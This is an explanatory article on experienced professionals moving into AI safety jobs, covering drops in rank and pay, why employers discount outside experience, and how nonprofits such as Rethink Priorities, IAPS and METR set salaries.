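# Taking a more junior, lower-paid job to move into AI safety

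## What experienced professionals are told about rank and pay

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or because people lose control of them. AI companies, universities, governments and nonprofits all work on the problem. Some of the nonprofits do technical research, some write policy proposals, and others train newcomers or make grants. Many of these nonprofits and their donors come from effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with given resources.

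Much of the field's career advice comes from the same movement. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit, publishes free guides, runs a job board and offers one-to-one calls with advisers. It narrowed its focus to AI in 2025 because it judged that most of the best ways to do good with a career were now in that field. Advisers, employers and applicants also discuss hiring on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

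People with ten or more years of work experience, whom these sources call mid-career professionals, often want to know how much rank and pay they will have to give up. The advice comes from guides, question threads and forum posts aimed at different readers, and there is no official answer.

### Two different resets

A seniority reset means entering a new field at a lower rank than one held in the old one. A salary reset is the drop in pay that comes with the move, whether from the lower rank, the employer's pay policy or both.

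People can lose rank without losing pay, or pay without losing rank. For example, a bank's deputy head of operations who becomes chief operating officer of a nonprofit with thirty staff gets a more senior title but may well earn less. A lecturer at a British university who joins a research nonprofit as one researcher among many gives up rank and may still earn more. In *Mid-career people*, a 2022 EA Forum post, Ben Snodin wrote that salaries at EA organisations were often $60,000 to $150,000, which compared well with UK academia but would probably mean a cut for people in finance or consulting. By that estimate, someone on $250,000 would lose 40 per cent even at the top of the range, while someone on $70,000 would gain 50 per cent at the middle of it.

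Rank is harder to compare than pay because the same title covers a different job in a small organisation. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review for senior managers and operations staff, warns that senior hires may occasionally have to take on administrative tasks. A chief operating officer in a small team may lead a hiring round or run an event, though payroll and tax almost always go to other staff or outside consultants. A manager who used to have a department for such tasks could keep the same title and still feel they had lost rank.

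### What the advisers say

The most optimistic advice dates from 2022, when donors had plenty of money and organisations could pay more than before. Snodin, who had moved to EA research after five years in finance, wrote a post for people aged roughly 27 to 50 who were hesitating over the same move. Snodin described the work as "well-compensated". The salary range in the post was Snodin's impression, not a survey result, and covered all EA work aimed at the long-term future, including AI safety.

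Even so, Snodin listed "You may well see a pay cut" among the downsides, along with less job security, since some people started on a six-month grant. Snodin invited anyone held back by salary to get in touch. One commenter found this too gloomy, arguing that organisations had room to negotiate and should not present lower pay as a cost of moving. Another commenter explicitly called for accepting less, writing that some people "should forgo their current income" to take jobs that funders were very willing to pay for.

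80,000 Hours' advisers have mostly pointed experienced people towards jobs for experienced people. In September 2023, in a thread Hoskin introduced in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a reader asked what someone with only half a career left should do. The team suggested filtering the job board for mid-level and senior vacancies, of which there were then 392, and applying for anything exciting. The advisers also said they had met many people who felt they had to give up their health and happiness to improve the world. They preferred that clients earn enough to meet their needs and live somewhere safe, partly because such people would last longer in the work. This advice leaves room for a pay cut if the new salary still covers those needs.

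The advice was much the same in February 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, a software engineer close to 50, with over 20 years' experience, asked whether to finish a PhD, apply for jobs or leave the problem to the next generation. The adviser replied that organisations constantly want experienced, mid-career people "in key roles", and suggested trying to use existing skills directly before acquiring new ones. The sample vacancies included a directorship of security engineering at Google DeepMind and a post at a nonprofit called Sage as "member of technical staff", a title that indicates little about rank.

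Another reader of that column complained of long applications that ended in poor offers. The adviser answered that a company's first offer is almost always the lowest it is willing to pay, so applicants should expect a low one and look up typical salaries beforehand. This was negotiating advice about companies in general, so the two answers together don't show that AI safety nonprofits offer key roles at low pay.

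The career review for senior managers comes closest to recommending a pay cut. In it, 80,000 Hours notes that salaries at AI safety organisations have risen and are often good by nonprofit standards, but that people with the right experience might find better-paid work elsewhere. A footnote adds that its advisers sometimes describe the move as an "impact sabbatical", in which the person takes a lower salary for a few years and then returns to the private sector. The argument is that if AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years, those years may be an unusually important time to work on it. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic about rank. The field is growing fast, so people who perform well can advance quickly, and the advisers have seen experienced candidates underrate their own skills.

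In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described how people move into AI safety within months. They take a crash course in the field, pick a broad type of work, talk to as many people in it as they can, and apply widely for jobs and fellowships, doing a portfolio project if they have spare time. A first job might lead to better opportunities after a year or two. Todd acknowledged the competition and said that someone who gets no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a startup, in government or in another cause, or could stay in their current job and help by donating or spreading the ideas.

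Todd did not discuss accepting a lower title or salary, and neither the career review nor the February 2025 column tells experienced people in general to accept either. Still, an experienced person who follows the playbook exactly, such as a department head, may end up as a trainee. The fellowships last from three months to two years, and the 2026 forum post *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out that most of them suit entry-level people.

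Career advisers had a good opening to address the question in July 2025, when the EA Forum hosted *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"), a thread with staff from 80,000 Hours, Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and Successif. Successif specialises in this group: Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. No adviser in the thread told a switcher to accept lower rank or lower pay, although several readers came close to asking:

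- A reader with more than 15 years of leading operations and project teams, in banking among other sectors, asked about ways in. Successif's adviser replied that operations and strategy roles did seem open to outsiders, and that smaller organisations may expect more familiarity with the cause. The answer did not touch on level.
- A reader with a mortgage and a family, who wanted to work in strategic foresight, could not leave for a job "paid significantly less". The reply suggested practising the new methods in the current job and publishing the results.
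- A 35-year-old who led a human rights project had spent six months applying for fellowships, internships and traineeships without success. An 80,000 Hours adviser recommended more feedback, more contacts and perhaps founding an organisation, but did not comment on the choice of trainee posts.
- A former project manager returning from freelance work expected a "most likely entry-level role". The advice included saying yes to volunteer opportunities.

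The last two readers had lowered their expectations before any adviser spoke. If that is common, part of the seniority reset comes from applicants' own guesses about what they can get. Aiming low doesn't reliably work either. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, a post based on conversations with dozens of such people at EA conferences, describes early rejections even for jobs junior to the applicant's experience. These rejections stem from how employers interpret a career spent in other fields.

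Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is more direct, though about only one occupation. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, sets out what each type of job requires. Information security, which includes protecting powerful AI systems from theft, requires either security expertise or "willingness/ability to start in junior roles", probably outside AI. An experienced security engineer therefore would not need to start in a junior role, but an accountant moving into security would, probably at an ordinary employer before reaching AI safety. The post's summary of jobs attaches this condition to no other type of work, and it describes several types as suitable for generalists, people whose strengths lie in areas such as management, operations or communications.

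The harshest versions circulate among forum users. *A proposed strategy* calls it "a bit unreasonable" to ask established people to quit their jobs and take a "massive pay cut" for a three-month programme with no promise of work afterwards. One commenter replied that the hardship might be useful because it selects for people who are really committed, but conceded that family obligations would stop some committed people too. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* reports "whispers of exploitation", in which newcomers have to do free work to get paid work and are expected to sacrifice themselves for the cause. This is hearsay, but unpaid work does happen. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article that draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, mentions one who built evaluation tools unpaid at night and on weekends.

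*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, from October 2025, questions whether many people should attempt the move. A successful applicant adds only the difference between their work and the next-best candidate's, and for many plausible values that gain is smaller than what they give up by trying. Someone prepared to spend savings on a sabbatical might do more good by donating the money. The post describes the problem as worst for mid-career people, who have the most to lose by switching.

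### Likely, worthwhile, temporary

Discussions of the step down in rank and pay tend to treat three separate claims as one: that it will probably happen, that it is worth accepting, and that it will not last. Someone can believe any one and reject the other two.

Nobody appears to have published figures comparing switchers' rank and pay before and after the move, so there is little evidence on how likely a drop is. The advisers say that people leaving highly paid industries will probably earn less. They make no such forecast about rank, and some people clearly avoid a drop in rank. 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* follows a crisis communicator from the United Nations and the Red Cross who now leads communications strategy at SaferAI, a product manager from the financial sector who became a research manager at the training programme MATS, and a portfolio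 manager who became head of finance at the startup Goodfire. None of them obviously lost rank. But 80,000 Hours picked them because they had succeeded, the article gives no salaries, and Goodfire is not a nonprofit. The product manager's search also took about 17 months and roughly 20 applications, partly because they would consider only stable, permanent jobs in London. Someone with less patience or less money might have settled for a junior post.

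Whether a drop in rank or pay is worth accepting depends on values as well as facts. The "impact sabbatical" argument is persuasive for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years and has a good chance of contributing. It is much weaker for someone who thinks such AI is decades away, or who would do the job only slightly better than the runner-up. If lower pay does screen out less committed applicants, as the argument about commitment claims, that benefits the employer but doesn't give the applicant a reason to accept it.

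The claim that the drop is temporary covers two different routes back. People who stay in the field can regain their rank through quick promotion, but they may still earn less than before if the nonprofit's whole pay scale is lower than their old industry's. An impact sabbatical restores pay only if people can return to their old industry at something like their former level. That may be harder to count on than it was: in the May 2026 interview, Todd thought AI could quite likely bring unemployment of around 10 per cent, even though partial automation often raises wages at first. Todd himself said that better opportunities would "hopefully" follow after one or two years. None of the advisers gives figures on how many people have recovered their old rank or pay by either route, or how long it took.

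## Why experience from other fields is discounted

AI safety employers often reject experienced outsiders at the first sift, before anyone has tested their skills. The fullest explanation is in the EA Forum post *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*. Its author, gergo (2025), thinks these applicants lack "context", meaning knowledge of the arguments about AI risk, the field's organisations and how each one hopes to reduce the risk. One highly skilled professional was rejected in the first round for a chief of staff role at Open Philanthropy and had no idea why. Shortly afterwards, they attended an EA conference and told gergo that they now understood.

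### What counts as context

The post's list is long, and mixes things to know with things to have done:

- what the various organisations do, which threats they worry about, and their theories of change (the steps by which their work is supposed to reduce risk)
- time spent volunteering, posting on the forums, going to EA conferences or getting advice from groups such as Successif
- more than 20 concepts, from "expected value" to "AI takeoff", a period in which AI abilities rise very quickly
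- books such as *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, and the views of the field's leading figures and best-known opponents
- the history of the movement, including the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX and the reasons some AI safety groups now keep their distance from EA

Not every job requires everything on this list, and gergo expects parts of it to matter less as the field grows. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety group, replied that applicants need to take AI risk seriously and to have thought about it, but needn't know the in-group's vocabulary, people or events. Kristoffersson warned job seekers that this might be a minority view among employers, and thought AI safety groups had hired too much from their own circles.

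People also confuse context with value alignment, meaning commitment to the organisation's mission. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* illustrated the difference with their own job outside AI, where they had context without alignment. They understood the product, the reasons for building it and everyone involved, but didn't think it was very good and would probably leave for something better. The commenter thought a long history in AI safety circles was a sign that someone would stay when a better-paid job came along. If employers do use it that way, they will also mark down sincere newcomers, who have no such history.

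People disagree about how long newcomers need to catch up. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that a mid-career professional could reach a reasonable level with a week of reading and a weekend workshop. One commenter was sceptical, but said that someone in operations might need only the basics at first. Tom Rowlands, an Open Philanthropy employee commenting in a personal capacity, thought senior jobs could require much more time. For example, a former venture capitalist who wants to make AI safety grants may need to know the weaknesses of competing theories of change and what other funders are doing. If Rowlands is right, a newcomer could be ready for a junior post well before one at their old level.

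### Why the discount grows with rank

For senior roles, gergo expects hiring managers to prefer a less experienced person with plenty of context on AI safety to an older newcomer who might argue with them about which AI risks matter most. Managers will assume that older people are harder to persuade, which gergo calls probably true on average but offers no evidence for. Context matters less in junior roles because employers can teach it. They seldom need to, because the movement already has many young people who know the field.

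The importance of context also depends on the kind of work. According to the post, context matters less in operations, communications, information security and the more experimental kinds of technical research, and more in strategy, fundraising from the field's own donors, and middle and upper management. This puts department heads at a disadvantage, since their main asset is management experience. Specialists may find the move easier. One commenter with a hardware background, who had spent five to fifteen hours a week for two years trying to enter the field, said that missing context had not been a limiting factor in job applications, but was still waiting for an acceptable offer.

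*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring, divides operations work into "hard ops", such as finance and law, and "soft ops", such as managing programmes or staff development. Organisations can usually hire outsiders for hard ops, but for soft ops they usually want someone who knows the field. The review, which also draws on five interviews with senior operations professionals, reports that employers filling senior operations posts face a trade-off between experience and commitment, because they mostly find committed juniors and uncommitted seniors.

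An anonymous grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, who had started in grantmaking early in their own career, defended hiring junior people. They argued that commitment and initiative don't depend on experience, so employers usually do better to hire someone young who can learn the job. Experience may also teach less than it seems to. Someone who has lobbied for laws for twenty years may have had little feedback on which actions worked, and people who have done such work often disagree about what helped. This is a reasonable objection to treating years of experience as a measure of skill in policy, but it is much weaker for payroll or recruitment, where mistakes show up quickly.

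Some older applicants suspect age prejudice. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on gergo's post, reported often meeting younger people in EA who assumed that older colleagues were closed-minded and difficult to work with. Patrick Gruban of Successif, who had just turned 50, had instead found people receptive. He did have to learn how a younger community communicates, which he compared to the adjustment anyone makes when switching fields. Two personal accounts can't show how common age discrimination is. But a manager who assumes that an older candidate won't listen is judging them by age, regardless of what they know about AI.

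### What employers say they want

Employers' own accounts are less dismissive of experience. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, published in September 2025, reports answers from 38 people running AI safety organisations. Several said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could be ready for jobs outside technical research after a short course or a fellowship. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience also seemed to be plenty. 80,000 Hours meant this to encourage readers, and told them they didn't need ten or more years of experience.

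Someone with twenty years of experience easily meets the requirement, but so does a rival with two. The later years probably add little to a person's chances at entry, though the published results don't compare such candidates or give the number of the 38 leaders who held the view. The leaders also reported difficulty finding good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience, so they clearly value some things that take time to learn.

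BlueDot, which runs free courses on AI risk, got a more favourable picture when it spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. According to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the managers most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. Few candidates have five years of experience in AI safety, so these employers look for a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. The sample profiles include a policy lead who has worked directly with government and an engineer who has built up teams.

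Even there, a few impressive projects can substitute for years of employment. BlueDot also says that lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable newcomers, and it recommends its own 30-hour course to address this. BlueDot therefore has an interest in the claim, though it may still be right.

In the last quarter of 2025, the training programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical work, and reported its impressions without measuring anything. Organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each supervisor can take on only a few juniors, so employers became extremely selective and looked for people who needed little supervision. Some interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, because experienced engineers were much better at spotting poor work by AI coding tools.

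On this account experience should be worth a lot, but it is hard to prove. MATS Research found that the most persuasive evidence was having worked with the candidate or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Praise from an unknown professor carried little weight, because employers assumed that every professor praises their students. They might well discount a glowing reference from a bank or a hospital trust for the same reason. An experienced outsider can therefore have the skills an employer is short of and still look riskier than a junior who spent three months on a fellowship with someone the employer knows.

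Job advertisements give a rough idea of which skills senior posts require. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skills required. Of these, 349 had leadership titles such as "director", "head" or "chief", at 142 organisations including companies and governments. Among the leadership posts, 52 per cent called for management skills, 36 per cent for operations and 9 per cent for research. People can bring management and operations skills from other fields. But the tags don't record years of experience, the level of context required or who got the job, so they can't show whether outsiders were hired.

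### Is there a junior job to take?

An applicant who keeps losing out on senior jobs may decide to start lower, but vacancies suggest that junior jobs are hard to find. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined all 69 open roles in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. It counted only 6 per cent as open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title contained a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title, and most of the rest did not indicate seniority.

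The sample is very small. Six per cent of 69 is about four jobs, so one more such job would have moved the figure by more than a percentage point. The count also covers only one day and leaves out every organisation whose vacancies a program could not read. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median among those was four. A mid-career applicant would easily meet that, so stated minimums probably don't keep them out.

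The snapshot also leaves out jobs that employers never advertise. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours, commenting on gergo's post, estimated that more than 80 per cent of senior hires in the movement are made without a public posting, compared with about 20 per cent of junior ones. If that is roughly right, an outsider who relies on job boards sees most of the junior openings and few of the senior ones. This could lead people to take junior posts even when an employer would have hired them at their old level.

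Fellowships are the other way to start at the bottom, and they are competitive. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports acceptance rates below 3 per cent at many technical research fellowships, and forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such programmes in 2026. Those people will have recent references from inside the field and will compete for the same few junior jobs. An experienced manager who applies for an assistant's post gives up their main advantage and competes where younger applicants are strongest.

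Job titles make it even harder to find the right level. In June 2026 Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, commented on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* about wanting a word for "more skilled". West wrote that "senior" means more years of formal experience in many fields, so using it in a job title discourages talented young people and attracts older people without the talent.

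West had considered other wordings and found fault with each. "If you can do X, apply" tends to test self-confidence. "If you have done X, apply" is easier to check but excludes people who could do the job but haven't done one like it. "Highly skilled generalist" sounds pretentious. Asking trusted contacts for names instead works well, but it means West hires nobody from outside that circle.

One reader, Brittany Miller, thought the remark about "untalented old people" hinted at ageism, and mentioned a BlueDot session on generalists where many questioners believed they had faced it. West denied any reluctance to hire older people and reported ticking the "20+ years of experience" box on conference forms. Another reader, Mark Aiken, suggested that employers describe the work better, pointing out that some chiefs of staff set strategy while others are essentially administrative assistants.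 This ambiguity also affects the vacancy figures, since AIS Hiring Snapshot counts "chief of staff" as a senior title.

West advised applicants to show clear success at the thing they want to be hired for. That is easier for a web designer with a portfolio than for a manager whose best work was running a department smoothly.

### Why pay tends to fall as well

Labour economists who study how changing occupation affects wages distinguish skills that are useful anywhere from skills that are useful only in certain kinds of work. An employer pays for what a person can do in the new job, so the person is no longer paid for skills the job doesn't use.

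Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) found in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* that five years in an occupation is associated with wages 12 to 20 per cent higher, other things being equal. Once they accounted for occupational experience, time in a particular industry or with a particular employer made relatively little difference. By that reasoning, an accountant who moves from a bank to an AI safety nonprofit should keep most of their market value if they remain an accountant, but not if they become a policy researcher.

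Few moves are all or nothing. Gathmann and Schönberg (2006), in *How General Is Specific Human Capital?*, treat each occupation as a mixture of tasks. In the simplest version there are only two kinds of task, analytical and manual, and $\beta$ is the weight an occupation gives to the analytical kind. The share of skill that a person carries over is then

$$1-|\beta_{\text{old}}-\beta_{\text{new}}|$$

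Someone who leaves a job with a weight of 0.75 for one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75 per cent of what they have learned. Gathmann and Schönberg used German survey data on 19 tasks and employment records from 1975 to 2001 to calculate how much a low-skilled worker with ten years in an occupation would lose by changing occupation. Moving to a similar occupation would cost about 10 per cent of the wage, and a move of median distance about 18 per cent. Skills tied to particular tasks mattered even more for the wage growth of university graduates, who are more like the people considering AI safety.

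How long the earnings loss lasts seems to depend on the kind of skill mismatch. *Skill mismatch and the costs of job displacement* (Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold, 2024) followed German workers whose workplaces had closed. Those who had to learn new skills returned fairly quickly to the earnings they could otherwise have expected, while those whose old skills were no longer needed permanently earned less. A manager who needs only to learn about AI risk resembles the first group, and a surgeon who gives up surgery for policy research resembles the second.

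These workers lost their jobs, whereas most people moving into AI safety choose to leave theirs, and nonprofit pay also depends on each organisation's policy. Still, if knowledge of an industry usually matters little, the argument about context holds only if AI safety is unusual enough to make a good manager from elsewhere worth so much less. It may be, at least for jobs that involve choosing between competing views of the risk. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing how insiders and outsiders perform once hired.

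### Some who kept their level

Some switchers find work at or near their old rank. Successif says it advised a school principal with project management experience who was offered a research manager's job at an AI governance think tank. Research managers are hard to find, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that they don't need to be great researchers themselves, so a principal's experience of managing professionals is relevant.

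Successif also lists a digital designer who became a project director, a consultant who became a research manager and an engineer who was offered a communications role. Other advisees stayed in the same occupation, such as product management or operations, and changed only employers. None of these moves is clearly a demotion. But Successif chose these examples itself and doesn't say how many of its other advisees found work, or at what level and pay.

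The operations director whom MATS hired in June 2025 began searching in 2023, at age 57. They had 30 years of leadership experience, most recently as managing principal of an urban planning consultancy. They made 24 job applications in 2024 and another 27 in the first four months of 2025. In those four months they had seven work tests and eight interviews with five organisations. In total, the search led to 50 rejections and one job.

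They say they offered MATS skills they already had when the search began. During the search they took courses, went to EA conferences, did contract work and spent six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of a small AI safety research group. This gave them context and three references from people in or close to the field. They could afford to work part-time while they looked, had their family's support and faced no deadline. Their new title is about as senior as their old one, and they have not published either salary.

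## How nonprofits set pay, and the dispute over market rates

Nonprofits set salaries partly by looking at what other employers pay, so their salaries depend on which employers they choose. The market rate is what the same person could earn in a comparable job elsewhere, and most people have more than one. For example, a candidate might be able to earn $75,000 at another charity or $150,000 at a company. An offer of $100,000 is a third more than the charity would pay and a third less than the company would. One commenter on the EA Forum post *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* listed eight possible bases for a salary, from what the employee needs to what their work is worth to the organisation. The commenter guessed that these would produce salaries anywhere from $40,000 to $400,000.

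### Choosing whom to compare with

Employers often start by comparing their pay with that of organisations that do similar work or hire similar people. In a 2024 job advertisement, GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, described its salaries as competitive with those of private foundations, universities, think tanks and the World Bank. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, compares its salaries with those at other foundations and in jobs of similar responsibility, according to a comment by its employee Sam Anschell on *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, needs engineers whom AI companies also want, and it advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page.

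Rethink Priorities, a think tank that works on animal welfare, global health and AI, has said that it bases pay partly on market rates, which it estimates partly from academic salaries. It pays more than universities do because it thinks academic salaries are too low to keep good people. One of its researchers said it paid less than Lightcone, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area, because its staff work remotely, it developed in animal welfare, where donors had less money, and most of its employees would otherwise work in universities or other nonprofits. A salary that suits former academics may not suit a former bank manager, who gets the same offer.

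Some nonprofits do much less research on pay. In an older survey by Animal Charity Evaluators, 40 per cent of animal charities had based their pay bands on another organisation's, and 20 per cent had used no method. If AI safety groups copy one another in the same way, several could end up setting pay based on one employer's guess about the market.

### Bands, location and budgets

Rethink Priorities sorts researchers into pay bands. People with less than two years of similar research experience typically earn $69,000 to $78,000. Those with two to four years, or a relevant advanced degree, earn $82,500 to $100,500, and senior researchers, with five to nine years, earn $114,000 to $118,000. The same scale applies to jobs outside research.

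Only relevant experience counts towards a new hire's salary band. A hospital manager with twenty years' experience and no research background would start in the lowest band, on $36,000 to $49,000 less than a senior researcher. Outsiders therefore earn less because they start at a junior level, even though no one has decided to pay them less. Promotion may be easier than entry, because Rethink Priorities often values experience gained there more highly than outside experience and lets staff move up without meeting the criteria for new hires.

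Rethink Priorities calculates every salary from title and experience and does not negotiate, so 80,000 Hours' advice to expect a low first offer is little help there. However, some Rethink Priorities research vacancies let applicants choose which title to apply for, and that choice can change the salary by tens of thousands of dollars.

Many employers also adjust pay for location. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, pays more in Washington, London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where staff can meet officials and other contacts in person. Critics think these adjustments subsidise people for living in expensive places. A new graduate can usually move somewhere cheaper, but moving is harder for a mid-career applicant who has a house, a spouse with a local job or children at school.

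Pay bands also make it hard to raise an offer for one strong candidate. *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* describes two charities that had recently tried to recruit people from GiveWell and the Gates Foundation. Both candidates were keen, but the new jobs paid considerably less. Matching their salaries would have meant paying them more than their new supervisors, so the charities would have had to give many other people a rise too. They decided the candidates' advantage over the runners-up was too small to justify that.

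Some American nonprofits also limit pay because they must publish their top salaries in their tax filings and fear that large figures will put donors off. Foundations have less reason to worry about this because they give money away instead of raising it. In the same thread, a former chief economist of the research group IDinsight, who sits on Rethink Priorities' board, said that both organisations steadily lost talented staff to the funders.

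### What the jobs pay now

Recent job advertisements illustrate the bands. IAPS's *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager* covers several levels of one team. Rethink Priorities advertised a junior post in AI safety and policy, *Special Projects Associate / Coordinator*, and a senior one, *AI Strategy Team Lead*. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, advertised for a *(Senior) Research Fellow*.

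| Employer | Junior role | Senior role | Closing or start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Research associate, $61,000–$70,000 | Senior researcher, $111,000–$130,000 | Start in April or May 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Special projects associate, $55,000–$70,000 | AI strategy team lead, $120,000–$200,000 | Closed April 2026 (junior) and February 2026 (senior) |
| Forethought | Research fellow, £80,000–£105,000 | Senior research fellow, £130,000–£150,000 | Closed November 2025 |

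Rethink Priorities offered $75,900 to $125,400, depending on level, in its job posting *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Economics Focus)*, which closed in June 2026. Those figures are exactly 10 per cent above the starting points of the lowest and highest research bands in its published pay scale, so the think tank has probably raised the scale since publishing it.

METR pays far more, in both engineering and operations. METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience at $285,548 to $428,581. In 2025 it advertised for a director of operations at $257,000 to $296,464, about double what IAPS offers a research manager.

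METR aims to match the base salaries of top AI companies, so its figures also give a rough idea of what an engineer could earn at one. They don't include company shares, and an older METR notice compared its pay with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". An engineer who chooses METR over a company may therefore still be giving up a lot.

The top of the pay band for an ordinary researcher at IAPS is $110,000. An engineer earning $285,000 would take a 61 per cent cut to accept that salary, while someone earning $75,000 at a charity or in government would get a 47 per cent rise.

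### Low pay as a test of commitment

Most of the dispute about market rates concerns EA organisations in general, including those working on animal welfare and global health. A common worry is that high pay attracts people who care less about the mission. In a small organisation, almost everyone makes decisions that affect its direction. For example, a less committed researcher may pick the most interesting question instead of the most useful one, and a less committed operations manager may hire people who are also less committed.

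People who hold this view don't necessarily want low pay. In one version, EA organisations shouldn't regularly pay over $150,000, or over 120 per cent of the market rate. The suggested ceiling is 80 per cent of the market rate, and the percentage falls as earning power rises. Someone who could earn $200,000 might get 60 per cent, or $120,000. Under that rule, experienced people from well-paid industries would give up the largest share of their income.

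Critics reply that accepting low pay is a poor sign of commitment because it depends heavily on family circumstances. Someone supporting a disabled partner may need $120,000 and care more about AI risk than a colleague with rich parents who would work for $60,000. Generosity is also different from good judgement. Research on the general population found a correlation of only about 0.24 between willingness to help others, including distant strangers, and a preference for the most effective ways of helping, so either trait accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Another researcher questioned whether the survey measured these traits properly, and noted that 0.24 is fairly large for personality psychology.

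The test is easier to defend where employers can't readily judge results. Some economists argue that low pay then helps employers find people who will work hard without close supervision. This could apply to AI safety, where it is hard to tell whether a strategy paper made a catastrophe less likely. Accepting a lower salary also requires applicants to give up money, while they can learn what to say in an interview.

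Even so, employers can look for commitment in other ways, such as asking how a candidate chooses between causes or whether they have kept a pledge to donate. METR advertised for a director of operations with a deep understanding of its safety work and excitement about it, while offering more than $250,000.

### Bidding for the same people

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* makes a different case against high pay. Each organisation can do more good by outbidding the others for talented staff, but when they all do this, they pay more for the same people, and newer and poorer groups lose out. The post argues that even the market rate is too much, because staff also get meaningful work, like-minded colleagues and status in the movement.

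Its main example is an office manager's job at an EA centre in New York, advertised at $85,000 to $100,000 when office managers in the city typically earned about $55,000. One reply pointed out that Google paid its office managers $85,000, that this job involved setting up a new office without a big local team, and that EA groups had been short of operations staff for over five years. Some operations staff could instead have worked as consultants or programmers, so the job title alone was a poor guide to what they could earn.

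The post's author agreed that technical AI safety researchers were an exception because they could earn more elsewhere. The bidding argument is therefore weakest for the highest-paid AI safety jobs. It is more plausible for junior generalists, whose alternatives may pay less.

Commenters also disagreed about whether bidding is harmful at all. Some thought important jobs should pay more because the money draws people to them. Others answered that a high salary may only show that an organisation is well established or struggling to hire. A very altruistic applicant might avoid a well-paid job, expecting someone else to fill it.

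The post's preferred remedy is a common salary formula, set by grantmakers or agreed between organisations. A lawyer who had worked on antitrust and AI safety replied that US courts would very likely treat such an agreement between employers as illegal without examining its effect on the market. Competition law covers nonprofits too. The lawyer thought funders might run less legal risk by capping salaries as a condition of their grants. Another commenter doubted that central salary rules would work in AI, because organisations could easily get round them.

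### Who says no to low pay

Supporters of market rates argue that low pay drives away the best applicants first, because they have the best alternatives. An organisation that pays 60 per cent of the market rate may attract dedicated people, but also people other employers don't want. Experienced candidates usually have more to lose than juniors, and more of them have mortgages and dependants.

Others doubt that higher pay would attract many more applicants. Someone who badly wants to work for a particular organisation may be about as willing to accept 60 per cent of the market rate as 90 per cent, so the extra money would go to people who would have come anyway. Many EA vacancies are already oversubscribed, and lower salaries would let employers create more jobs.

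Some candidates would take the job at either salary, but others could consider it only at the higher one, and these probably include more people with high earning power. Nobody in the debate could say how large each group was. In AI safety, the shortage of senior people and the competition for junior posts suggest that higher pay is more useful for senior roles.

Commenters on *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* had a similar argument about GiveWell's pay. One, who runs a nonprofit in northern Uganda, doubted that most of GiveWell's ten best-paid staff could easily earn more than $200,000 in the private sector. Another went through the staff's careers, which included an investment firm, management consulting and applied economics, and concluded that most could earn more in business. The first commenter then changed their mind. A salary that looks very high to other charities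 can still be a large pay cut for the person receiving it.

Low pay also favours people who have other financial support. Someone with a well-paid spouse can accept a job that may be impossible for someone with student debt or ageing parents. One charity worker remembered colleagues judging each other's commitment by hardship. They considered one woman committed because her electricity supplier had cut her off, and said the job was a hobby for another whose spouse earned well.

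A commenter in the GiveWell thread objected to claims that people "can't afford" nonprofit work, since professional staff at an average American nonprofit probably earn more than the US median. This is a fair point about most individuals, and a pay cut from $250,000 to $120,000 need not leave someone poor. But an employer may still be unable to hire its preferred candidate if that person has financial commitments that $120,000 won't cover.

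### What donors make of low pay

Some donors trust an organisation more when its staff accept low pay. They find it hard to judge whether a charity works, so they take the sacrifice as evidence that its staff believe it does. One donor admired managers at a marine conservation group who slept on volunteers' sofas to save money, and felt uninspired by an EA chief operating officer's salary of $227,461. Someone replied that the same job in industry would probably pay at least double.

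Supporters of higher pay reply that donors should care about results. If donors treat salaries as waste, charities will compete to look efficient by underpaying staff. Higher pay can also free up time for work, for instance by covering childcare, and some of it goes back to charity. Anschell reported giving up or donating a little over half of one year's income.

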